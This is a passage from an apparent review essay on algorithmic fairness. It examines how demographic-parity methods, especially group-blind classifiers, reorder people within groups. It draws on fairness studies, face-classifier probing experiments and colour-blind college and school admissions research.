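The simplest measure is a count of the people moved in each direction. In the hair-length example, the best group-blind rule moved 12 members of B up, from rejection to acceptance, and 2 down. Group-specific thresholds moved 10 up and none down. These counts also depend on how many people a method accepts, which varies widely. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking Individuals*, found that on US census records one method gave a favourable prediction to 0.5% of people and another to 39.3%.

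A rank correlation ignores the number of acceptances. *Kendall's tau* takes every pair of people and checks whether two rankings agree on who comes first:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Suppose the original model ranks four women in the order Ana, Bea, Cleo, Dora, and a new model ranks them Ana, Cleo, Dora, Bea. Four of the six pairs keep their order, but Bea now ranks below both Cleo and Dora. Tau (τ) is therefore (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. If there are no ties, the share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ)/2. Parity is meant to change the order between groups, so only a tau calculated within each group is evidence of intra-group disparity.

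Tau gives a reversal at the bottom of the list as much weight as one at the cutoff, where it can change a decision. It also misses reordering that happens after scoring. One method in the study by Goethals and colleagues flips the decisions of randomly chosen people within each group. Tau is 1 because the scores stay the same, but a woman with a high score can be rejected while a woman with a low score is accepted.

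Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, took a third measure from economics, where inequality indices describe how unevenly a population shares its income. They replace income with a benefit, b, equal to the decision minus the label plus 1. A person whom the model accepts undeservedly gets 2, a person it classifies correctly gets 1, and a person it rejects undeservedly gets 0. For n people with an average benefit of μ, the index is

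I = (1/2n) Σᵢ [(bᵢ/μ)² − 1].

The index splits exactly into two parts. The between-group part is the value the index would have if everyone received their group's average benefit. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the index values inside each group.

In one of their examples, a classifier accepts half of each of three groups. One group has four members, only one of whom deserves acceptance, and the classifier rejects that person and accepts two of the others. The acceptance rates are equal, but the index is 0.2.

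Speicher and colleagues also tested the index on the records of 5,786 criminal defendants. They trained models with increasingly tight limits on how much the rate of wrongly predicting that someone would reoffend could differ between white and non-white defendants. As the between-group part fell, the within-group part for white defendants rose almost steadily. Over some of the range, total unfairness rose too.

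The within-group figure can be higher even when no one loses out to a less qualified member of their group. The next table applies the index to the hair-length example, assuming outcomes match the predicted probabilities.

| Rule | Expected errors in 200 decisions | Between-group part | Within-group part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cutoff | 80 | 0.003 | 0.197 | 0.200 |
| Group-specific thresholds | 84 | 0.000 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
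| Best group-blind rule | 85.6 | 0.000 | 0.214 | 0.214 |

Most of the increase in the within-group part comes from group-specific thresholds, which preserve the order within each group. The exchanges under the blind rule add only 0.004. When a rule makes equal numbers of undeserved acceptances and undeserved rejections, as all three do here, the total index is half the error rate. The index therefore depends mostly on how many mistakes a rule makes, and hardly at all on whether those mistakes are random or follow hair length.

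The same caution applies to *Stairway to Fairness* (2025), a study of recommender systems, including one for jobs. It found that unfairness was always greater within groups than between them. With a few large groups, most differences between individuals are bound to fall within the groups, whether or not a model uses proxies.

### Seven methods on five data sets

Goethals and colleagues trained a neural network on each of five data sets, applied seven fairness methods with their default settings, and compared the order of people's scores before and after. The protected attribute was sex in the US and Dutch census records and race in the criminal and law-school records. The fifth data set covered 649 Portuguese students, with male students as the protected group.

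Three of the methods adjust the decisions of a finished model. One sets group-specific thresholds, one flips the decisions the model is least sure of, and one is the random flipping described above. None of them changes the scores, so their tau is 1 by construction. The other four work on the data or the training:

- Learning Fair Representations replaces the features with new ones that should carry no information about the group.
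- Disparate Impact Remover alters the features to weaken their link with the group, while trying to keep people in order within each group.
- Adversarial debiasing trains the classifier against a second model that tries to predict the person's group.
- Meta Fair Classifier trains a classifier to satisfy whichever fairness measure the user chooses.

The table gives tau within the protected group for these four.

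| Data set | Fair Representations | Impact Remover | Adversarial debiasing | Meta Fair Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Criminal records | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Dutch census | −0.01 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Law school | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.90 | −0.87 |
| Students | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

The most extreme figures seem to reflect a method failing rather than a necessary effect of parity. Learning Fair Representations preserved almost none of the original order in the two census datasets, but it also accepted everyone in the Dutch data and almost nobody in the US data. Within each group, its scores predicted the labels no better than chance.

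Meta Fair Classifier nearly reversed the order on the law-school data, with an AUC of 0.12 compared with 0.88 for the ordinary network. Reversing its scores would make them almost as accurate as the ordinary network's, so the scale was most likely reversed. Goethals and colleagues instead treat the result as a sign of how random the effects of these methods can be.

Adversarial debiasing is more informative because it didn't collapse on any of the data sets. It reversed between 4% and 13% of the pairs within the protected group (tau of 0.93 to 0.73). On three data sets, the new order predicted the recorded labels almost as well as the old one, with the AUC within the protected group falling by 0.005 or less. On the US census, the AUC rose from 0.811 to 0.834. Only the students' order became clearly worse, with the AUC falling from 0.819 to 0.757, and there the method also widened the gap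 in acceptance rates from 10 points to 57.

Not all of these methods are DLPs. The three that adjust finished decisions require each person's group at decision time. So does Disparate Impact Remover in its usual form, because it shifts a person's features by an amount that depends on their group. The other three can be DLPs if the finished model does not take the group as an input. But Goethals and colleagues write the ordinary network's score as a function of both the features and the group, so their networks may have had sex or race as an input. Their results show that training for fairness can reorder people within a group, but not how much of the reordering comes from hiding the attribute.

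Methods based on causal models can also reorder people within groups. *Counterfactual fairness* requires that a person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to another group, according to an assumed model of what causes what. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) compared how several algorithms ranked 40 Black men from a law-school data set and found that three counterfactual methods radically changed their order. It also proves that, for some causal models, a counterfactually fair algorithm does not preserve the order of people within groups.

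### Reordering or retraining noise?

Some of the reordering may come from retraining rather than from the fairness method. A neural network usually starts from random weights, so training it twice on the same data gives two somewhat different rankings. Goethals and colleagues do not report the tau between two ordinary networks, which would show how many reversed pairs to expect from retraining alone. Without that figure, readers cannot tell how much of the 4% to 13% is due to adversarial debiasing. The three methods that adjust finished decisions avoid this problem because they reuse the original network's scores.

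Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) come closer to an answer in *When mitigating bias is unfair*. They ran each of five methods ten times and recorded which people got a different decision than they did from an ordinary model. The table gives the share of people whose decision changed in an average run, then the share for whom it changed in all ten.

| Data set | Adversarial debiasing: average run / every run | Group-specific thresholds: average run / every run |
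|---|---|---|
| US census | 11.6% / 4.2% | 8.6% / 8.5% |
| Criminal records | 16.5% / 1.5% | 16.0% / 13.5% |
| Dutch census | 20.7% / 13.0% | 18.2% / 17.3% |

Adversarial debiasing clearly affects different people from one run to the next, but requiring a change in all ten runs is a strict test. Suppose some people each have a 77% chance of a changed decision in any run, independently of the other runs, and everyone else has none. If an average of 16.5% of decisions changed per run, only about 1.6% would change in all ten. The figures for the criminal records are therefore compatible with a method that targets mostly the same people each time. Krco and colleagues also compare against only one ordinary model for each split of the data, so they do not measure how much an ordinary network would vary.

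Fairness training may itself add to the randomness. Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, cite earlier work showing that optimising only for accuracy and group fairness can make nearly equivalent models disagree more about individuals. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reviews research that found group fairness scores also vary substantially between training runs because of randomness in training.

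If proxies rather than chance caused the changed decisions, the same kinds of people should lose out each time a model is retrained. Krco and colleagues found that the women affected by adversarial debiasing differed in marital status and education from those affected by Learning Fair Representations, but the distinguishing features changed when they retrained the models. This is some evidence against a stable proxy effect in those data. The evidence is indirect because they compared the two sets of affected women with each other, rather than with women who kept their original decisions.

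### Who gains and who loses

Some of the changes work against parity. Krco and colleagues found that, on the US census data, moving men up or women down accounted for more than 37% of the changes under exponentiated gradient reduction, an in-training method, and more than 15% under Learning Fair Representations. They think some of these moves are probably side effects of larger changes that keep the model accurate.

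Methods with similar accuracy and parity also affected different people. Fewer than 9% of the people whose decision changed under at least one method had it changed under all of them. The gains can also miss part of the disadvantaged group. On the US census data, women's acceptance rates improved relative to men's, but younger women were largely left out. The p-% figure, which compares the two rates, exceeded 90 for the whole population but was below 50 among people under 26 for most methods.

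Research from 2025 and 2026 provides more evidence about effects on whole groups than about exchanges within them. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found large increases in the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and large decreases in the other group's rate in 31.3% to 62.5%.

*Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of systems that warn colleges about struggling students, found a more basic problem with some of the methods it tested. They treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one, although a group's size doesn't show whether it is disadvantaged. A college using such a method could end up helping the wrong students.

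Some of the movement is avoidable. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) shows that the p-% figure rises most when a method changes decisions to accept people from the disadvantaged group and reject people from the other group. A method that made only these changes would move nobody in the disadvantaged group down, but choosing them requires data on each person's group. In *Within-group fairness*, Kim, Yu and Kim (2023) add a within-group condition to training and report that it improved fairness within groups without reducing accuracy or fairness between groups.

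### When the original order is itself unfair

All these comparisons take the ordinary model's ranking as the standard. *A Canonical Data Transformation for Achieving Inter- and Within-group Fairness* (2023) defends this choice by arguing that, among members of the same group, the most accurate scores are the fairest. That is true only if the labels are correct. Goethals and colleagues also assume correct labels in their experiments, but they acknowledge that it is then unclear why anyone would depart from those labels to achieve demographic parity.

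They prove a theorem about what happens when the labels are biased. Let p(x, a) be the probability that a person with features x in group a would have the favourable outcome in a world without bias. Let S(x, a) be the score of a model that fits the biased data perfectly. The best fair decision accepts everyone whose p is above some cutoff. According to the theorem, separate cutoffs on S for each group can reproduce every such decision if and only if, within each group,

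p(x, a) ≤ p(x′, a) implies S(x, a) ≤ S(x′, a).

The bias may lower the scores of everyone in a group, even by different amounts, but it must not put a weaker member above a stronger one.

Their example is a model that uses years of education, which are independent of sex, to predict who has a high income. The fair probability is years/50 for everyone, but society underpays women, so the model gives women only 90% of the fair probability. With a cutoff of 0.5, a man needs more than 25 years of education and a woman needs almost 28. (The figures are chosen for easy arithmetic.) Lowering the women's cutoff to 0.45 corrects the bias completely. The model already ranked the women in the right order, so there was no reason to reorder them.

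A DLP could not make this correction, because education does not predict sex. If the data also included hair length, a DLP could move towards parity by favouring people with long hair, but this would disrupt the correct order among women. The bias that Lipton and colleagues added to the admissions records also did not change the women's order, so it does not justify a DLP rejecting the five women.

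The case for reordering is strongest when bias depends on how clearly a person appears to belong to a group. Favier and Calders (2024), in *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?*, imagine a model that screens CVs and unfairly favours men. One man writes about himself in the third person, so his CV is full of the word "he", while another writes in the first person. The model detects the first man's sex more easily and so gives him more of the unfair advantage. Raising the second man's rank would then be fair, even though both are men.

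Favier and Calders use this possibility to criticise both sides. They call earlier proofs that group-specific thresholds are best "tautological", because the proofs assume that bias does not change the order within each group. They also think many training methods are inconsistent, because they fit the recorded labels as closely as possible while reordering people in ways that only make sense if those labels are wrong.

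For group-blind rules, the second criticism has an exception. Suppose past managers did not know applicants' sex but marked each application down in proportion to how likely it was to come from a woman. If B is the group of women and δ is the size of the penalty, the recorded chance of a hire is

η(x) = p(x) − δ · P(B | x).

An employer who wants to accept everyone with a fair chance of at least c′ should therefore accept when η(x) ≥ c′ − δ · P(B | x). The best group-blind rule has this form, because its cutoff also falls linearly as P(B | x) rises. If fair decisions would have accepted men and women at equal rates, then an employer using this rule to achieve parity, with the same number of places, would accept the same people as those fair decisions. Group-specific thresholds would not achieve this, because they would help women whose applications looked male, and who had suffered little,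 as much as women who had borne the full penalty.

This success depends on the penalty following the group signal. A parity constraint depends only on how many men and women a model accepts, so it can't identify which women the managers treated unfairly. Suppose half the women mention a career break, the other half mention a women's sports club, and no man mentions either. The managers took 0.2 off the chances of women with a career break and left the other women's chances unchanged. Both details identify women with certainty, so they carry the same group signal, and the best rule gives all the women the same lower cutoff. That cutoff gives the sports club members help they did not need and the women with career breaks too little.

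If some men also take career breaks, a break becomes a weaker sign that someone is a woman. The rule then gives the largest bonus to the women from the sports clubs, whom the managers had never penalised.

An employer cannot tell which of these situations it is in from acceptance rates and recorded labels. It would need separate evidence about individual applicants, which it could get, for instance, by having new assessors rate a sample of old applications with the suspect details removed. If the new ratings were higher mainly for the women whose applications looked most typically female, that would support a correction that follows proxies. If they were higher only for women with career breaks, it would be better to correct directly for the penalty on career breaks.

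## What changes when a model can reconstruct the attribute almost perfectly?

If an applicant's features determine the protected attribute exactly, hiding the attribute places no limit on what a model can do. Lipton and colleagues show this in one step. Suppose there is a known calculation g for which z = g(x). Then anyone can rewrite a group-aware rule f(x, z) as

f̃(x) = f(x, g(x)).

The new rule takes only x as input, so it satisfies treatment parity, yet it makes the same decision as the old one for every applicant. In the ten-person example, the thresholds were 0.38 for women and 0.62 for men. If every application had a field containing either "husband" or "wife", a program could set g(x) to 1 for "wife" and 0 for "husband", then accept applicants whose p + 0.24·g(x) is at least 0.62. A sufficiently flexible DLP would learn such a rule, since it is the most accurate one for that parity.

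In 2018, Lipton and colleagues thought it unlikely that other features would fully determine a protected attribute. This is more plausible when the input is a photograph or free text. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models and found that gender remained strongly recoverable after anonymisation and the replacement of gendered words, because of a small set of word choices that included the gender-neutral *Fachkraft* ("skilled worker"). Ethnicity was much harder to recover.

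An employer using a DLP also has a reason to make the encoding more complete. Lipton and colleagues point out that adding features that predict the group can improve a DLP's performance even if those features are irrelevant to the outcome. Suppose the employer in the hair-length example also records handwriting, which indicates the correct group for 80% of people and is unrelated to hair or score within each group. The employer can now reach parity by rejecting applicants who score 0.6 only if their hair and handwriting both suggest A, and accepting applicants who score 0.4 only if both suggest B. The expected loss falls from 5.6 correct decisions to about 4.3, close to the 4 lost under group-specific thresholds.

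Handwriting would be useless to this employer without the parity requirement. Adding handwriting to the model's inputs defeats the purpose of hiding the attribute, but it reduces the number of qualified members of B who lose places from two to an average of about 0.4.

### Face photographs and a parity penalty

The argument above concerns what a powerful model could do. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) examines what trained models actually do, using image classifiers trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The study used nine of the 40 attributes labelled in each photograph, including sex, youth, smiling and eyeglasses. In each of the 72 possible ordered pairs, one attribute was the label to predict and the other was the protected attribute.

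For each pair, they trained ResNet50, a standard image network, with 12 different strengths of parity penalty. The penalty added to the training loss was

λ × (average output for group 1 − average output for group 0)²,

where each output lies between 0 and 1 and λ sets the strength. The protected attribute entered only through this penalty, so the finished networks were DLPs.

The last layer of the network turns each photograph into 2,048 numbers, and the decision depends on a weighted sum of them. After training, Lohaus and colleagues froze these numbers and fitted a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict the protected attribute from another weighted sum. If the network had reached parity by discarding information about the attribute, the probe should have become less accurate as λ rose.

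The probe's accuracy tended to rise with the penalty strength λ in 71 of the 72 pairs, as measured by Kendall's tau, and the relationship was statistically significant in 62. The one negative result was well within chance. When the task was to predict whether annotators had called someone attractive, a stronger penalty raised the probe's accuracy at predicting sex by more than eight percentage points, to 98%.

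The best group-blind rule, η(x) ≥ c + κΔ(x), helps explain this. A network that approximates it has to estimate the group signal Δ(x), and the accuracy of that estimate matters more as stricter parity raises κ. The network computes its decision from a weighted sum, so the signal has to be in a form that a weighted sum can use, which is also the form a linear probe detects.

The 72 results are not independent, because they reuse the same photographs and descriptions. Only 16 of the pairs had sex or youth as the protected attribute; the others used traits such as eyeglasses or a fringe. But Lohaus and colleagues found similar patterns with a smaller network, with Kamiran and Calders's relabelling method, and with race and gender in a second set of photographs. Penalizing the absolute difference between the groups instead of its square gave fewer significant results.

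### A network with two heads

A probe can recover information that the network never uses in its decisions. Lohaus and colleagues therefore built a network that explicitly uses its prediction of a person's sex, to see whether the penalised networks behaved the same way.

Their network has two outputs, called heads, which are both weighted sums of the same last-layer numbers v(x). The first, f(x), predicts the label, and the second, g(x), predicts the protected attribute as a number close to 0 or 1. Training minimises the usual logistic loss for f plus the squared error (g(x) − z)². Afterwards, the user combines the heads into a single score,

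F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂,

and accepts people for whom F(x) is above zero. The constant a₁ is the bonus or penalty for appearing to belong to group 1, and a₂ moves the cutoff for everyone. Lohaus and colleagues searched a grid of values for the most accurate pair that kept the gap within a chosen limit.

If g were always exactly right, this rule would set a separate threshold for each group. Members of group 0 would need f(x) above −a₂, and members of group 1 would need f(x) above −(a₁ + a₂).

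The two heads can then become one. Writing f(x) as w_f·v(x) + b_f and g(x) as w_g·v(x) + b_g gives

F(x) = (w_f + a₁w_g)·v(x) + (b_f + a₁b_g + a₂).

This is a single weighted sum plus a constant, as in an ordinary classifier. Someone inspecting the merged network would find no input for sex and no output that predicts it. The merged network is also formally a DLP, although its designers built it to adjust scores by apparent sex.

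Lohaus and colleagues compared four methods on eight prediction tasks, with sex as the protected attribute. The table shows the number of tasks on which each method could reduce the gap by the required amount, and its accuracy on the "attractive" task after the larger reduction.

| Method | Needs sex at decision time | Gap halved | Gap cut by 80% | Accuracy on "attractive", gap cut by 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
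| Group-specific thresholds | yes | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 77.2% |
| Two-headed network | no | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 77.0% |
| Relabelling | no | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 76.7% |
| Parity penalty | no | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 | not reached |

The two-headed network did almost as well as group-specific thresholds because it could nearly always distinguish men from women. It is also easier to adjust, since a₁ and a₂ can be changed without retraining, while each new penalty strength requires training a model again.

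### Who would have received a different decision

To compare the penalised networks with this explicit design, Lohaus and colleagues looked for values of a₁ and a₂ that made F's decisions match each network's. On the "attractive" task, F's decisions differed from a penalised network's about as often as those of a copy trained from different random starting weights did. In the other direction, subtracting a multiple of g from the penalised network's score recovered the decisions of an unconstrained network about as well as retraining one did. The match was somewhat worse for some of the most strongly constrained models, including those that predicted youth.

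They then tested how decisions would change if a person appeared to belong to the other sex. For each photograph, they kept f(x) but replaced g(x) with the other group's median value. In the networks closest to parity, this changed up to about 30% of decisions, compared with roughly 7% when they only retrained the network. With relabelling, up to 35% changed. On the "smiling" task, where the penalty had narrowed the gap only from 15 points to 10, few decisions changed, and the effect was hard to distinguish from retraining noise.

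The people affected are those whose f(x) lies between the two groups' cutoffs. In the ten-person example, with cutoffs of 0.38 and 0.62, the rejected man at 0.6 would have been accepted as a woman, and the accepted women at 0.6 and 0.45 would have been rejected as men. Sex therefore determines the decision for three of the ten people, although parity changed only two decisions. The 30% in the experiment is likewise the share whose decision depends on apparent sex, not the share who gained or lost because of the penalty. Because retraining also changes decisions, the method can identify people who were probably affected but cannot prove that any one person was.

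Keeping f(x) fixed is also a strong assumption. *FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of about 53 percentage points between the sexes' acceptance rates in an ordinary network trained on the "attractive" labels. The score f(x) may therefore already depend heavily on apparent sex, and the term a₁g(x) may partly cancel that dependence. If so, a realistic change of apparent sex would alter both terms, and fewer decisions might change than when f(x) is fixed. Lohaus and colleagues accept that equal values of f(x) need not mean equal merit when the labels are biased, but they still conclude that such fairness-trained networks are likely to be unlawful in many US settings.

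### The people a 98% accurate model misreads

A model that reconstructs the attribute with 98% accuracy still encodes it only partially, and would misclassify 200 of 10,000 people. Suppose its cutoffs are 0.38 for women and 0.62 for men. If it misclassifies a woman as a man, it rejects her with a score of 0.55 while accepting another woman with 0.40. The same intra-group disparity appears in the hair-length example, where an average of 0.14 qualified members of B would lose their places at a 98% match, compared with two at 80%.

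Misclassifying a person's sex changes the decision only if their score lies between the cutoffs for women and men. If 30% of people had such scores, and mistakes about sex were unrelated to scores, about 60 of the 200 misclassified people would get a different decision. Some of them would gain, such as men the model classified as women.

A model can also treat people unequally when it predicts their sex correctly. In the two-headed network, 94% of the values of g(x) were within 0.1 of 0 or 1, but the rest were closer to 0.5. If the full bonus for women is 0.24, a woman with a g(x) of 0.6 gets only 0.144. Her cutoff is then about 0.48 instead of 0.38, even though the model correctly predicts that she is more likely a woman than a man.

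The mistakes may also fall repeatedly on the same kinds of people. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) tested how well Google's language model Gemma-2-9B could infer gender from names. It was right about 87% of the time. Its errors clustered among names with ambiguous or less common gender markers, such as Anindya, Chiharu and Jiao, for which it often guessed female. A parity correction based on such guesses could work well for people with common English names and badly for others. If many employers used the same model, it would misclassify the same applicants each time they applied.

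### Methods that try to remove the attribute

Lohaus and colleagues do not expect their finding to hold for *fair representation learning*, which trains a network so that its internal numbers carry no information about the group. They did not test these methods and leave open whether group information might remain in earlier layers.

Some later results fit their expectation. In *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025), the information about the protected attribute fell as the penalty rose, the opposite of the pattern in the face classifiers. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), Parikh, Petersen and colleagues reduced a probe's AUC for the protected attribute from 0.98 to about 0.62 on chest X-rays, but none of the methods they tested removed the information completely.

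Shkabrii and colleagues tested adversarial debiasing on US census records. The method is meant to make the group hard to predict, but a linear probe's accuracy for the protected attribute rose from 71.7% without it to 80.0% with it. A more flexible probe's accuracy rose only from 79.1% to 80.1%, so most of the information was already there and training made it easier for a linear probe to extract. The same could be true of some of the increases Lohaus and colleagues measured, since they used only linear probes.

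Shkabrii and colleagues' method divides the network's internal representation into a part used for decisions and a part meant to absorb information about the group. On the "attractive" task, it narrowed the gap in acceptance rates from 53 points to 18. But a linear probe could still recover sex from the part used for decisions with 88.2% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network. A flexible probe reached 94.5%.

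Successfully removing information about the attribute can itself lead to different treatment. Suppose 40% of men and 20% of women have a disease. If the network's internal representations must have the same overall distribution for both sexes but still distinguish sick people from healthy ones, the network has to represent some men differently from women with the same diagnosis.

Parikh and colleagues provide some evidence of this. They widened the difference between groups in several data sets by deleting half the positive cases from the group that had fewer, then trained models to remove group information. On Taiwanese credit data, the probe's AUC for predicting the group fell from 0.63 to 0.52 overall, but rose from 0.62 to 0.69 among people with the same label. The within-label AUC also rose on two of the other four tabular data sets, but fell on the remaining two and on the X-rays.

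### Larger models and language models

Large pretrained image models come close to fully encoding the protected attribute before any fairness training. Shkabrii and colleagues trained small networks on features from CLIP, a widely used model of this kind. When they used no fairness method, a linear probe recovered sex from the networks with 98% to 99% accuracy, so a parity penalty could make sex only slightly easier to recover.

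Nobody appears to have repeated the 2022 experiment on a language model by training it with increasingly strong parity penalties and probing it each time. The closest work shows that language models can infer a protected attribute and act on it without such a penalty. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added one line to anonymised résumés, naming an alumni group from either a historically Black college or a mostly white one. That line biased the models' interview decisions.

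Karvonen and Marks then found the direction in each model's internal activity that separated Black from white people in a different data set, and shifted the activity for every applicant to the midpoint along that direction. The bias fell sharply, which suggests that the models had been responding to race and not just to the colleges' reputations. Across all their hiring tests, the biases favoured Black and female applicants, by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates.

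However, information that can be recovered from a model does not always affect its decisions. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a probe of the internal activity of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, inferred the gender of the name at the end of a message with up to 72% accuracy. But changing the name had no effect on the model's answers.

Training against bias does not always make a model represent groups more clearly. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of Llama 3 before and after alignment training, which teaches a model to give acceptable answers. When the words "black" and "white" could refer to either race or colour, the aligned model was less likely to represent them as races. It was also more likely to associate "black" with negative words, guilt and weapons, doing so in 91.4% of cases, up from 64.1% before alignment. Making a smaller aligned model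 represent the words as races reduced its rate of these associations from 97.3% to 71.2%. Unlike a parity penalty, alignment training does not directly reward a model for working out who belongs to which group.

Probe results for language models also depend on which internal representation researchers probe and what text they use. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), adversarial training reduced a probe's accuracy for gender from 76.9% to 70.0% in one representation of patients' records, but another representation in the same model still revealed gender almost perfectly. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), a probe scores an AUC of 0.70 on text where about seven sentences in ten mention no demographic attribute. The same probe on the same model scores 0.55 on a sample of 100 sentences with even fewer clues. A low score can therefore mean that the test was too weak to find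 the information. This is less of a concern with CelebA, which has over 200,000 photographs, all of faces.

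## What does group-blind selection in schools and colleges show?

American schools and colleges were trying to admit racially mixed classes without considering race long before computer scientists named DLPs. They face the same problem as the employer. Admissions staff know from past classes or census figures which features are more common among Black and Hispanic applicants, but the rule for judging an applicant may use only those features, not race. Economists call this "color-blind affirmative action". Their studies use records from real institutions to estimate what is lost by hiding race. Officials wrote most of the rules, so these studies are better evidence about blind selection in general than about trained models.

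### The cost at seven selective colleges

In *An Economic Analysis of Color-Blind Affirmative Action* (2006), Fryer, Loury and Yuret used records of students who entered seven selective colleges in 1989. They imagined each college could keep only half of these students but wanted the percentage of Black students to stay the same.

For each college, they fitted one linear equation to predict a student's class rank after four years and another to predict whether the student was Black. The inputs included scores on the SAT (a standard admissions test), rank in high school, parents' education, and the average income and racial make-up of the student's postal district. If β and γ are the weights in the two equations, the best linear group-blind rule ranks applicants by

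(β + θγ)·x,

where θ is just large enough to meet the target. The term θγ·x is a bonus for features that are common among Black students. This procedure is a DLP in all but name, though no college actually used it.

The table gives the average predicted class rank of the students each policy would keep, scaled so that selection with no racial target scores 100. College B had the smallest loss from race-blindness and College D the largest.

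| Policy | Average of seven colleges | College B | College D |
|---|---|---|---|
| No racial target | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No racial target, ignoring SAT scores | 96.9 | 98.5 | 93.9 |
| Racial target, group-aware | 98.7 | 99.6 | 97.4 |
| Racial target, group-blind | 96.2 | 98.7 | 90.8 |
| Random selection | 83.6 | 87.2 | 85.0 |

Hiding race lowers the average by 2.5 points, from 98.7 to 96.2. A college would lose a comparable 3.1 points by ignoring SAT scores. Measured from 100, the blind policy loses about three times as much as the group-aware one. An earlier version of the paper, *Color-Blind Affirmative Action* (Fryer, Loury and Yuret, 2003), put the loss at four to five times as much.

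These percentages look small partly because every student in the data had already been admitted to a selective college. Even random selection loses only 16 points, so careful selection can gain at most that much over it. The blind policy loses 23% of that possible gain, and the group-aware policy loses 8%.

The lack of data on rejected applicants is also the study's main weakness. A student admitted with low test scores probably had other strengths, such as an excellent essay, that the equations leave out. Fryer and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias their estimates in either direction and that they have no remedy. The equations also explain less than 40% of the variation in class rank, and the table compares their predictions rather than students' actual results.

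### From academic features to proxies

The blind rule meets its target by changing the weights on applicants' features. At College A, the weights changed as follows, measured in percentiles of predicted class rank.

| Feature | Weight for predicting class rank | Weight in the blind rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 more points in SAT maths | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| 100 more points in SAT verbal | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| 10 percentiles higher in high school | 3.1 | 0.5 |
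| Father has a degree | 4.4 | −2.8 |
| Postal district all Black instead of none | −11.7 | 25.1 |

At three other colleges, the weight on SAT maths went from positive to negative, so of two otherwise identical applicants, the one with the lower maths score would rank higher. Fryer and colleagues write that the blind rule gives more weight to high-school grades, but in their figures that weight fell at four of the seven colleges.

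They do not report which Black students gained or lost, but the weights show how large the reversals could be. Suppose two Black applicants to College A have the same grades and test scores. The first has a father with a degree and lives in a district that is 5% Black, while the second has a father without a degree and lives in a district that is 80% Black. The first applicant's predicted class rank is 13 percentiles higher, yet the blind rule puts the second ahead by 22 points. To make up the difference, the first would need over 500 more points on the verbal test, which is scored from 200 to 800.

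Something similar happened at the University of California, which had to stop using racial preferences starting with the class entering in 1998. Antonovics and Backes (2014), in *The Effect of Banning Affirmative Action on College Admissions Policies*, found that its campuses changed the weights they gave to SAT scores, high-school grades and family background. The new weights offset much of the fall in minority admission rates, but far from all of it. Among both minority and non-minority applicants, they hurt those with relatively strong academic records and affluent, educated parents. Admissions staff thus produced intra-group disparity without a learning algorithm.

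Admitted students' average expected first-year grades stayed about the same. This is consistent with the simulations, which hold the share of Black students fixed, because a university that accepts less diversity loses less in expected grades from blind selection. At Berkeley, one of the most selective campuses, the admission rate for underrepresented minorities fell from 52% to 25%, while the rate for everyone else fell only from 32% to 28%.

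### Does blind selection discourage study?

Fryer and colleagues also predict that blind selection will weaken the incentive to study. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B study hard. Let a₁ be the chance of admission for someone who studies hard and a₀ the chance for someone who doesn't. A blind rule based only on academic qualifications must offer these same two chances to both groups, so

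rate(A) − rate(B) = (0.6 − 0.4)(a₁ − a₀).

Exact parity then requires a₁ = a₀, so studying no longer improves anyone's chances. As the target approaches parity in the model, the share of students who work hard falls towards zero. Group-specific thresholds avoid this because students compete only with their own group, so studying still improves their chances.

The result is this extreme because the college in the model sees only academic qualifications. A college that also sees applicants' neighbourhoods can favour some neighbourhoods and still reward study within each. Even so, the weights at College A imply a much smaller reward for doing well in maths.

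In *The effect of banning affirmative action on human capital accumulation*, Antonovics and Backes compared the SAT scores and high-school grades of college-bound students in California with those in other states, before and after California banned affirmative action. They found little evidence that achievement fell or that the racial gap widened, although two earlier studies had found a wider gap in test scores. Their data end with students who left high school in 2001, and the university expanded its outreach to minority students at the same time as the ban. The result is evidence against a large, rapid loss of effort, but the study could have missed a small or slow one.

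### Neighbourhood tiers in Chicago

Chicago's selective public high schools used racial quotas from 1980 to 2009 and then replaced them with a system based on neighbourhoods. Ellison and Pathak (2021), in *The Efficiency of Race-Neutral Alternatives to Race-Based Affirmative Action*, studied the new system's effects at the two most selective schools, Payton and Northside. Their data include rejected applicants, unlike the data in the college study.

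Each applicant gets a composite score out of 100, based equally on an entrance exam, an earlier state test and school grades. The city also ranks about 800 census tracts by six characteristics, including income, adult education and the share of single-parent households, and divides them into four tiers. Each school fills 30% of its places by score alone. It splits the remaining 70% equally between the tiers and admits the highest-scoring applicants within each tier.

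Ellison and Pathak used applications from 2013–14 to compare this plan with two alternatives. One selects by score alone. The other adds about three points to the scores of Black and Hispanic applicants and about one and a half to those of applicants with low family income, enough to match the racial and income mix under the tiers.

| School and plan | Black or Hispanic | Mean score | Lowest score | Gap in mean scores |
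|---|---|---|---|---|
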